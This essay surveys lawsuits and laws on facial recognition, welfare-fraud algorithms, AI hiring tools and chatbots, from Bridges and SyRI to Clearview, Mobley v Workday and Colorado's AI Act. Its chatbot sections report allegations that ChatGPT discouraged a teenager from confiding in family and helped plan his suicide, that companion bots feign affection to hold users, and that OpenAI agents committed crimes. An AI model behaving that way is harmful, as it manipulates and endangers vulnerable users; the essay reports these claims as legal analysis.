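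*South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology* (Jacques, 2022) reported that the trials would restart in Cardiff, partly to test the system for discrimination. According to Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, the National Physical Laboratory then evaluated the software and found no statistically significant differences by race or sex at a match threshold of 0.6, but found that lowering the threshold introduced racial bias.

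The force's new chief constable, Jeremy Vaughan, drew a broader conclusion in ITV's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). He said the study confirmed that the force's use of the technology did not discriminate, and that the police could now better demonstrate that it was "fair, legitimate, ethical and proportionate". A laboratory test of error rates cannot show most of that. But the police had to look for bias because of the equality claim, and the reassuring result gave them a better argument for the cameras than they had before Bridges sued.

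### London in 2026: the claims that nobody made

A second British challenge reached the High Court in 2026. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police. Officers had stopped Thompson, an anti-violence volunteer, near London Bridge after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. The police paid Thompson an undisclosed settlement over the incident and changed their policy, so the case concerned the new policy of September 2024.

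Squires also represented the claimants in the High Court case *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). This time the police had written rules that let them use the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or when intelligence suggested that a wanted person would be nearby. To find crime hotspots, they divided London into hexagons and marked those with crime rates in the top quarter of their local police area. Thompson and Carlo argued that these rules still gave officers too much discretion, the same argument that had succeeded for Bridges.

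The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April. They held that the policy constrained officers enough, and the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) contrasts this with the gaps in the South Wales policy. They also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could reach and how well they worked, because neither question was relevant to whether the policy was clear enough.

Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the equality duty. The judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, called the lack of an equality duty claim a missed opportunity, since Bridges had won on that duty. The case also challenged a general policy, and the appeal judges in 2020 had said that the effect on everyone might count in such a challenge,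 but that argument remains untested.

There were reasons to keep the case narrow, since the proportionality argument had failed for Bridges and the police could answer an equality claim with the National Physical Laboratory's results. But this choice kept several facts about the watchlists out of the decision. The Met's recent watchlists held 10,000 to 17,000 names, compared with 400 to 800 in South Wales. According to evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, reported by Oswald and colleagues, the number of people correctly identified averaged 0.06 percent of the names on a watchlist. Two lists were the same size, which suggested that the police might have reused one in different places instead of drawing up a new list for each occasion. The judges noticed this but could not rule on it, because the case was about what the policy said and not whether officers followed it.

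The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the ruling an "important victory for public safety". The judges had declined to consider whether the policy could cover permanent cameras, calling that speculation. Two months after the ruling, the force announced its plan for fixed cameras in central London. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch, his co-claimant's organisation, asked supporters to help pay for the appeal in *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026).

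### SyRI: a privacy ruling with discrimination in the background

A privacy claim can end a surveillance system when the government will not explain how it works. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from different agencies to identify people who might be committing welfare, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and benefits. Officials used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, and did not have to tell people that it had flagged them as a risk.

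The organisations that sued included privacy and human rights groups and the country's largest trade union federation. Their public campaign strongly emphasised class, because the government was treating whole districts as suspect. Philip Alston, the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief making a similar point.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague decided the case on the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the public nor the court could check how the model reached its results. The judges held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between preventing fraud and protecting privacy.

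Discrimination was part of this reasoning. The judges said that a system used in so-called problem districts might make unintended links based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. Since the state had not revealed the model, they could not tell whether it had dealt with this risk. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anybody. The worry was realistic, however, because the Dutch data protection authority found later that year that the tax office had used people's nationality in a discriminatory way when checking childcare benefit claims.

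The court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding effect. The government did not appeal and stopped using the system. This was a much stronger order than Bridges obtained, mainly because the fault was in a national law and the government had chosen to maintain secrecy rather than fix the problem.

Parliament then passed a different law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect in March 2025 and which opponents called "Super SyRI". It lets four kinds of partnership between public bodies, some of which also involve private companies, pool and analyse data, mainly to fight organised and financial crime. The Act permits data sharing on a large scale, though it is not a direct substitute for a welfare-scoring system. With some exceptions, the partnerships must publicly explain the logic of their automated analyses, which addresses the complaint about secrecy. The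 court's order did not address the objection to treating a district as suspect, and the Act does not give neighbourhoods a say.

### Glukhin: a protester with something to lose

The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on facial recognition in *Glukhin v Russia*, in July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester whom the authorities were prosecuting. Police found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

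Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, and the government neither confirmed nor denied it. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that they had, because the police had found him quickly and the government offered no other explanation. If courts required direct proof, a state could defeat such claims by keeping no records.

The judges unanimously found breaches of Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. They said that live facial recognition required the highest level of justification and that using it against a peaceful protester, over a minor offence that had endangered nobody, was not necessary in a democratic society. Glukhin won the proportionality argument that Bridges had lost, largely because police arrested Glukhin and a court fined him for a protest, whereas police did not stop Bridges.

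The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and did not rule facial recognition unlawful in general. Russia left the Convention system in 2022 and passed a law against enforcing later judgments, so the ruling matters more to countries that remain in it. Their governments now have to justify live facial recognition to a high standard, at least where they use it against protesters.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

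Most American lawsuits over police facial recognition have begun with someone being jailed. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours over the theft of watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry security image to an old driving licence photograph of him. Police then put his picture in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him.

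This procedure can make a bad match look like two pieces of evidence. The software selects someone who resembles the thief, and the witness then confirms the resemblance.

Williams sued in 2021 with help from the ACLU, alleging an unlawful arrest under the Fourth Amendment and racial discrimination under Michigan's civil rights law. The city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted new rules:

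- Police may not arrest somebody solely because of a facial recognition result.
- They may not go straight from a facial recognition match to a photo line-up without independent evidence linking the person to the crime.
- Officers must have training that covers the software's higher rate of misidentifying people of colour.
- The department must audit cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

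Most of these rules address the complaint about the arrest, while the discrimination claim is reflected mainly in the training. Detroit police kept the technology, but the settlement is fairly demanding because the parties could agree on details, such as line-ups, that a judge might not have ordered, and because a federal court can enforce it for four years.

The Kentucky case concerns a similar mistake. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated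 conclusion by AI".

Meredith also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. This was an early ruling, and Osorio still has to prove what he alleges. But the ruling shows other officers that they may have to defend themselves in court if they rely on a match alone.

The rule was hardly new. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police policy already required officers to treat matches only as leads. Under the model policy published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), facial recognition likewise does not by itself establish probable cause. The ruling adds a possible penalty for ignoring such a policy.

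A rule against relying on software alone may do little if officers can find weak evidence to go with it. In Florida, the ACLU is representing a man named Dillon, whom police arrested over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer left important facts out of the warrant application, including the poor quality of the image, the differences between Dillon's appearance and the suspect's, and a licence plate search suggesting that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county at the time. If Dillon wins on that argument, police would probably learn to disclose more to judges, but they could go on searching faces.

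Few people can sue over a wrongful arrest linked to facial recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts just over a dozen such arrests in recent years. People whom the software identifies correctly, or whose faces it searches without finding a match, have no wrongful arrest to sue over. Residents of Norfolk, Virginia, have brought a broader challenge, arguing that the city's network of license plate cameras amounts to an unreasonable search without a warrant. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026) reports that the case, which involves 176 cameras, is on appeal. A victory could lead to a warrant requirement, which would constrain police much more than a duty to corroborate facial recognition matches.

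Opponents who want a ban are still asking legislators for one. Markey and four other members of Congress reintroduced their facial recognition moratorium bill on 25 September 2026. It would withhold federal grants from states and local governments that do not adopt matching bans. According to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026), the sponsors are using Dillon's lawsuit and another that the ACLU filed in Maryland to make their case.

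## Lawsuits against companies: privacy, discrimination and product defects

The US Constitution restrains police officers but not private companies, so people suing the maker of a face search engine, a hiring tool or a chatbot need other laws. They have mostly used an Illinois statute on biometric data, the federal statutes on job discrimination, and the law of defective products. These laws require very different kinds of proof.

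| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Usual defence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (Illinois) | The company took a faceprint or fingerprint without written consent | The law does not cover this company or this data | Large settlements, and a court order limiting Clearview AI's customers |
| Discrimination | The software screened out a protected group more often, and the vendor is answerable for it | Employers make the decisions | No finding yet on whether the software discriminates |
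| Product defect | An unsafe design caused the injury | The output is protected speech, or the user misused the product | A settlement on undisclosed terms in the leading case |

### A right to sue over a missing signature

Illinois passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008, after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and its customers did not know who would get their prints. Under the act, a company must tell people in writing that it is collecting a biometric identifier, explain why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It may not sell the data.

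The Act lets any "aggrieved" person sue, and companies argued that this covered only people who had suffered real harm. Stacy Rosenbach sued the theme park operator Six Flags for taking her teenage son's thumbprint for a season pass without the required consent. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that plaintiffs "need not allege some actual injury or adverse effect", according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Supreme Court Decides Actual Harm Not Required to Bring Claim*. A plaintiff has to show little more than that a company collected a scan without the required consent.

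The British judges in Edward Bridges's case would not multiply the effect of one scan by the number of people scanned, but damages under Illinois law do grow with the number of people affected. A negligent violation carries damages of $1,000 and a reckless or intentional one $5,000, so a class action for a million people could ruin most companies. *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, lists settlements of $650 million by Facebook, $100 million by Google and $92 million by TikTok.

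In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, and White Castle, a burger chain whose staff logged in by fingerprint, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. Legislators responded the next year by limiting each person to one recovery. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied that limit to cases already under way, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers expect settlements to shrink. The amounts at stake are still very large. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) describes a class action that an appeals court let proceed last summer.

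Since harm is not in question, companies do better by arguing that the Act does not apply to them. Samsung won because phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company held their data, as Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports. An eyewear company with an online try-on tool has relied on an exemption for health care data, but there is no final ruling yet.

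### What the two Clearview cases changed

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites, turns each face into a set of measurements and sells searches of the resulting database. In May 2020 the ACLU sued it in Illinois alongside groups that represent survivors of sexual exploitation, sex workers and Latina women. The plaintiffs wanted the company to delete the faceprints it had taken from Illinois residents without consent and to stop taking more.

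Clearview argued that Illinois could not regulate conduct in other states, that the Act did not cover photographs and that the First Amendment protected its work. The ACLU responded to the free speech argument by saying that capturing a faceprint, unlike publishing a photograph, is conduct. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, and the parties settled in May 2022.

A court-enforceable consent order permanently bars Clearview from giving most private businesses and individuals nationwide access to its database. It also barred the company from selling to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and gave residents a way to block searches for their faces. The plaintiffs did not get the deletion they had asked for. The ACLU announced a "big win". Clearview also claimed "a huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit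 with ACLU*.

Both descriptions are defensible. Clearview once sold searches to private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage, and its customers are now government agencies and their contractors. This change matters to a woman hiding from a violent former partner, but it does much less for undocumented immigrants, whom the ACLU also named among those at risk, because federal agencies can still search the database. The database kept growing, from over three billion faceprints when the ACLU sued to more than ten billion, by Clearview's own count, when it settled.

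Other plaintiffs had brought class actions, which a federal court in Chicago combined. Clearview said it could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated for a share of the company. The class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake if Clearview went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since the deal's approval. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025 and valued the stake at $51.75 million.

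None of the eight original class representatives would accept the deal. Their lawyers had proposed other strategies, including bankrupting Clearview through litigation. The lead lawyers found four new representatives. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024). One objection was that people suing over Clearview's growth would earn more the more it grew. Public Citizen, the consumer group that took the case to appeal, argued that the settlement made class members endorse the activity they were suing over.

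On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit set the approval aside, but on the narrower ground that nobody had represented the people who would get the fewest shares. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everybody else one. The judges saw no inherent problem with paying the class in equity or with leaving Clearview's business alone. They thought the nationwide claims were weak without a statute like the Illinois one, and left the larger argument about surveillance to "the political branches".

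The class settlement has therefore put no new limit on Clearview, and the case is back with the lower court. Laws in other states have had more effect. The judges noted that when states such as California and Virginia passed laws covering biometric data, Clearview extended its opt-out programme or stopped doing business there.

### Mobley v Workday: is the vendor responsible?

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and none hired him. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

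A rejected applicant can seldom prove that anyone meant to discriminate, especially when software did the screening. Mobley relies mainly on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful for its unequal effects, without proof of intent. The plaintiff must show that a specific practice caused substantially worse outcomes for a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice, which in a race or sex case means showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

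Workday argued that it was not the employer. Federal discrimination statutes cover employers, employment agencies and unions, but do not list software vendors. Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but in July 2024 she accepted his argument that it could be liable as an agent of employers, because the statutes define an employer to include its agents. She reasoned that a company could be an employer's agent if the employer had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by rules the employer sets would not qualify, because it takes no part in the decision. She also worried that employers could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing their hiring.

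The judge was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to proceed. Still, the theory changes who can sue in practice, because one case can cover hundreds of employers. Otherwise, each applicant would have to sue each employer, usually without knowing what software had read the application.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claims. Under the federal age law, people have to opt in to a collective action, unlike a class action, which includes them unless they opt out. The ruling therefore mainly allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants, and more than 15,000 have joined. The lawyers have since asked for nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability, and in June 2026 Lin let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif.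 Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

Workday asked the judge on 10 November to refuse to certify the classes and to break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its case. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that employers switch on and configure the features themselves, so the court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was acting as anyone's agent. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

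That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected, with or without AI. The relevant test is whether older applicants are rejected more often when the feature is on. The plaintiffs' own expert could not tell, because the data Workday handed over did not include age. South Wales Police had a similar gap because it deleted the data of everyone its cameras had not flagged. Without records of a protected characteristic, it is harder to accuse a system of discrimination and harder to clear it.

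Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software treats any group worse than others, and the case may end without an answer to that question if thousands of people have to pursue their claims individually.

### Chatbots as defective products

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Her son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their son Adam, who was 16. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, although OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

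If the parents had sued only over the words on the screen, they would have faced two strong defences. American courts have long refused, on free speech grounds, to hold artists and publishers liable for suicides that families blamed on a song or a game. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides.

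A product claim concerns choices the company made before any conversation began. The plaintiff argues that the design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury, typically by showing that a safer design was available. The Raines and Garcia pointed to missing age checks, chatbots that imitate affection to keep people talking, and the lack of any mechanism that ends a conversation in a crisis. There was a precedent from 2021, when a federal appeals court let parents sue after a fatal crash over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because their claim concerned the app's design rather than anyone's message.

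Section 230 also fits chatbots badly because it protects companies from liability for content that somebody else provided. A social network carries what its users write, but OpenAI's model generates its own replies, so it is hard to identify anyone else who provided them.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the free speech question in Garcia's case, declining at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the product claims that concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it, but she also let the company argue that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote.

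Her distinction will be difficult to apply. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. A chatbot's tendency to agree with a despairing teenager also results from how the company trained it, but a jury would see that tendency only in the words the teenager read, so the company could raise the free speech defence again. Plaintiffs must also prove that a defect caused the harm. OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit by arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that Section 230 protected the company anyway.

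Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. The terms are secret and no jury heard the evidence, so the main legal result is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which does not bind other courts.

Families have nevertheless copied the approach. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports product-liability claims that no court has tested. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Many of the California cases are now part of one coordinated proceeding.

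### Eight attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own states' courts. Florida had sued in June. The states' main accusation is that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

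The states' consumer protection claim is in some ways easier to make than Garcia's. They mainly have to show that OpenAI misled the public, which they can do without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The disputed statements are also OpenAI's own, so Section 230 gives it little protection, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that such claims had recently led to a settlement with Meta, which agreed in August to $18 billion over children's safety on its platforms.

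The attorneys general also objected to dangerous medical advice and to the collection of minors' data, which Montana pleaded under its privacy law, and they cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence that OpenAI's agents can commit crimes. Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Besides penalties and changes to ChatGPT, some of the suits ask for limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that anger about everyday harms would lead to rules against catastrophe, and in these suits a complaint about teenagers came with a demand about frontier models.

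*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the coalition has eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, whereas 42 took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants policies covering every AI company. No court has yet ruled on whether the company deceived anyone.

### The safeguards that followed

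The remedy matched the complaint most directly in the privacy suits. Facebook's settlement required it to delete the face templates of Illinois class members unless they agreed to let it keep them. In November 2021 the company shut down the system that recognised people in photographs and promised to delete more than a billion templates worldwide. Regulators were also pressing it, but few of them could threaten damages as large as those it faced in Illinois.

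Litigation has done much less to bring about testing of hiring tools. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit every year, dates from 2021, before Mobley sued. The audits compare results by race and sex but not by age or disability, so they would not detect the age discrimination alleged in the claim that 15,000 people have joined. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but New York's state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city was barely enforcing the law. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, which addresses Lin's worry about outsourcing. Companies can also challenge such laws in court, and xAI, supported by the Justice Department, has challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

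Chatbot companies changed their products before any court ordered them to. Character.AI added a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline around the time Garcia sued, and in late 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to these changes, though in the same months federal regulators were asking questions and states were writing statutes on companion chatbots. Companies can reverse voluntary changes, whereas Clearview cannot resume selling to private buyers without breaching a court order.

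Age limits work only if a company knows how old its users are. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of failing to check whether its users are children. Stricter checks would address the second accusation but could make the first worse, because a common way to estimate age is to scan the user's face. In Illinois, a company that created a faceprint from a child's scan would need a written release from the child's parent.

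## Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and its replacement

Derek Mobley's lawyers still cannot show whether Workday's software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required companies to check for such patterns themselves, before anyone sued. In May 2026, before that law took effect, legislators replaced it with one that mainly requires companies to tell people when software has influenced a decision about them. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, sponsored both laws.

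### A duty to look for discrimination

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Differential treatment means treating someone worse because of the characteristic. The word "impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, the theory Mobley relies on, so a company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

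The Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, health care, insurance, legal services or essential government services. Developers who built these systems and deployers who used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. This standard resembles the one in negligence law, where a company is liable for a bad outcome only if it neglected sensible precautions.

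The Act also set out what deployers had to do:

- **Risk programme:** a written policy, with named principles, processes and staff, for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination.
- **Impact assessment:** a document, renewed at least once a year and within 90 days of a major change, on the system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination.
- **Yearly review:** a check that each system was not discriminating.
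- **Report:** a notice to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated.

A company that met its obligations gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the attorney general could try to rebut. The Act set no maximum gap in outcomes between groups and, unlike New York City's hiring law, did not require an outside auditor. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid most of the paperwork under certain conditions. Private parties could not sue a company for breaking the Act.

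Supporters nonetheless considered the law strong. A press release from one of the sponsors, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*, quotes praise for its protection against "biased or error-prone AI systems".

### What the replacement keeps

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" and does not contain the phrase "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026) refers to the old law as the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act" and the new one as the "Automated Decision-Making Technology Act", which reflects the change of subject.

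| Provision | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Helps make a major decision and could alter the outcome | Affects the outcome of a major decision as more than a trivial factor |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None |
| Risk programme | Required | None |
| Impact assessment | At least yearly | None |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
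| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role, with more detail on request |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
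| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The provisions dropped in the replacement all concerned discrimination between groups. The surviving rights concern one person's data and one decision, and the right to correct data follows the procedure in Colorado's privacy statute. Legislators had moved from the discrimination frame to one much closer to the privacy frame.

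EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removed important testing requirements and exempted many of the industries most likely to use such software. For example, insurers that follow a separate state law on algorithms count as complying, and most of the new law does not apply to health care providers except when they act as employers.

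The replacement is stronger in a few places. The 2024 Act left "human review" undefined, but the new law requires reviewers to have training, the authority to overturn the decision and access to the main evidence, and forbids them to simply defer to the software. It also confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under existing discrimination law, and voids contracts that pass the cost of one company's discrimination to the other. Discriminating through software is therefore still illegal in Colorado, but companies no longer have a specific duty to check for it.

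### One rejected applicant under each law

Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for a job at a Denver warehouse company with 300 employees. Software scores 400 applications, and a manager interviews the 20 highest-scoring applicants. The software gives fewer points to people who left school long ago, which pushes older applicants down the list, and the woman does not get an interview.

Under the 2024 Act, the company would have had to assess the software that year for foreseeable discrimination, including by age. Comparing scores across age groups would probably have revealed the pattern, although the Act did not require that comparison. If the company had concluded that the software was discriminating unlawfully, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The applicant would have learned the main reasons for her rejection and could have appealed to a person. She would have had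 no right to see the assessment, but correcting the scoring could have helped every older applicant after her, including those who never complained.

Under the 2026 Act, a company can notify job applicants that it uses screening software by putting a link on the job page. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the part the software played. She can ask for the software's name, version and developer, which would help anyone considering a suit like Mobley's. She can correct a wrong graduation date but cannot dispute the score itself. She can also ask for a trained person to reconsider her application, though a company that rejected 380 people may reply that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

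A diligent reviewer may grant the applicant an interview. The other older applicants stay rejected unless they also request a review, and the company never has to compare their scores with those of younger people. The applicant could still sue for age discrimination, but she would need evidence of a pattern, which the 2024 Act might have led the company to record.

### Two years of second thoughts

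The first objections came from the Democrats who ran the state. Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and, according to JD Supra's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205*, urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. His signing statement, quoted in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), warned that a patchwork of state rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition". Businesses similarly objected to the cost of yearly assessments, and they faced penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Within a month, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to revise the law.

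Attempts to amend the Act failed in the regular session of 2025. That May, Polis, Weiser and other leading Democrats asked for a delay until January 2027, and in August Weiser called the law "really problematic". A bill in that month's special session, as first considered, would have repealed the Act and made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could collect the full damages from either. The version that passed only moved the start date from February to June 2026.

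That clause points to a conflict among the law's opponents. Software companies and their customers both wanted fewer duties, but each had reason to want the other held liable for discriminatory decisions. The 2026 Act resolved this conflict by dividing liability according to fault.

Polis convened a working group, which published a proposed rewrite on 17 March 2026, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. Legislators took up the replacement at the start of May and passed it on 12 May. LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that all nine sponsors of the 2024 Act were Democrats, while the replacement's sponsors included several Republicans.

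### The "woke AI" argument

xAI's main claim was about free speech. It argued that Colorado was forcing it to make its chatbot, Grok, abandon objectivity and promote the state's views on race. It also argued that the Act was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and denied people equal protection. The last of these claims let the federal government in, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles it to join equal protection cases that it certifies as important. It was the first time the department had joined a case against state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

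Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon put the argument in political terms, saying that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology" (Justice Department, 2026). President Trump had already used this counter-frame in July 2025, in an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing, and his December order on state AI laws singled out Colorado's.

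The Justice Department's legal argument starts from the premise that most software that sorts people will produce some differences between groups. A company that faces penalties for unequal effects therefore has a strong incentive to adjust its software until the differences disappear. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* describes the department's next point, that when places are limited, as in hiring, making software more favourable to one group makes it less favourable to another. The department concludes that the state would be pushing companies to treat people differently by race, which the Constitution rarely allows.

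The department also attacked an exemption in the 2024 Act for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which it regarded as permitting discrimination that Colorado favored. This part of the counter-frame is especially effective because the department accepts that discrimination is wrong and argues that the law causes it.

Defenders of disparate impact reply that the 2024 Act covered only "unlawful" effects, and that an unequal effect is not automatically unlawful, since employers can justify the practice behind it. They add that a company can often reduce a gap without giving anybody points for race or age. For every applicant, the warehouse company could stop scoring graduation dates, which are weak evidence of whether somebody can do the work.

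The exemption was also narrower than its critics suggested. It covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, such as software that finds more people to invite to apply. It did not mention choosing among the people in that pool. In its introduction, xAI's complaint quotes the exemption's words about diversity but leaves out those about expanding the pool. The Act also stated that it imposed no obligation that would infringe First Amendment rights.

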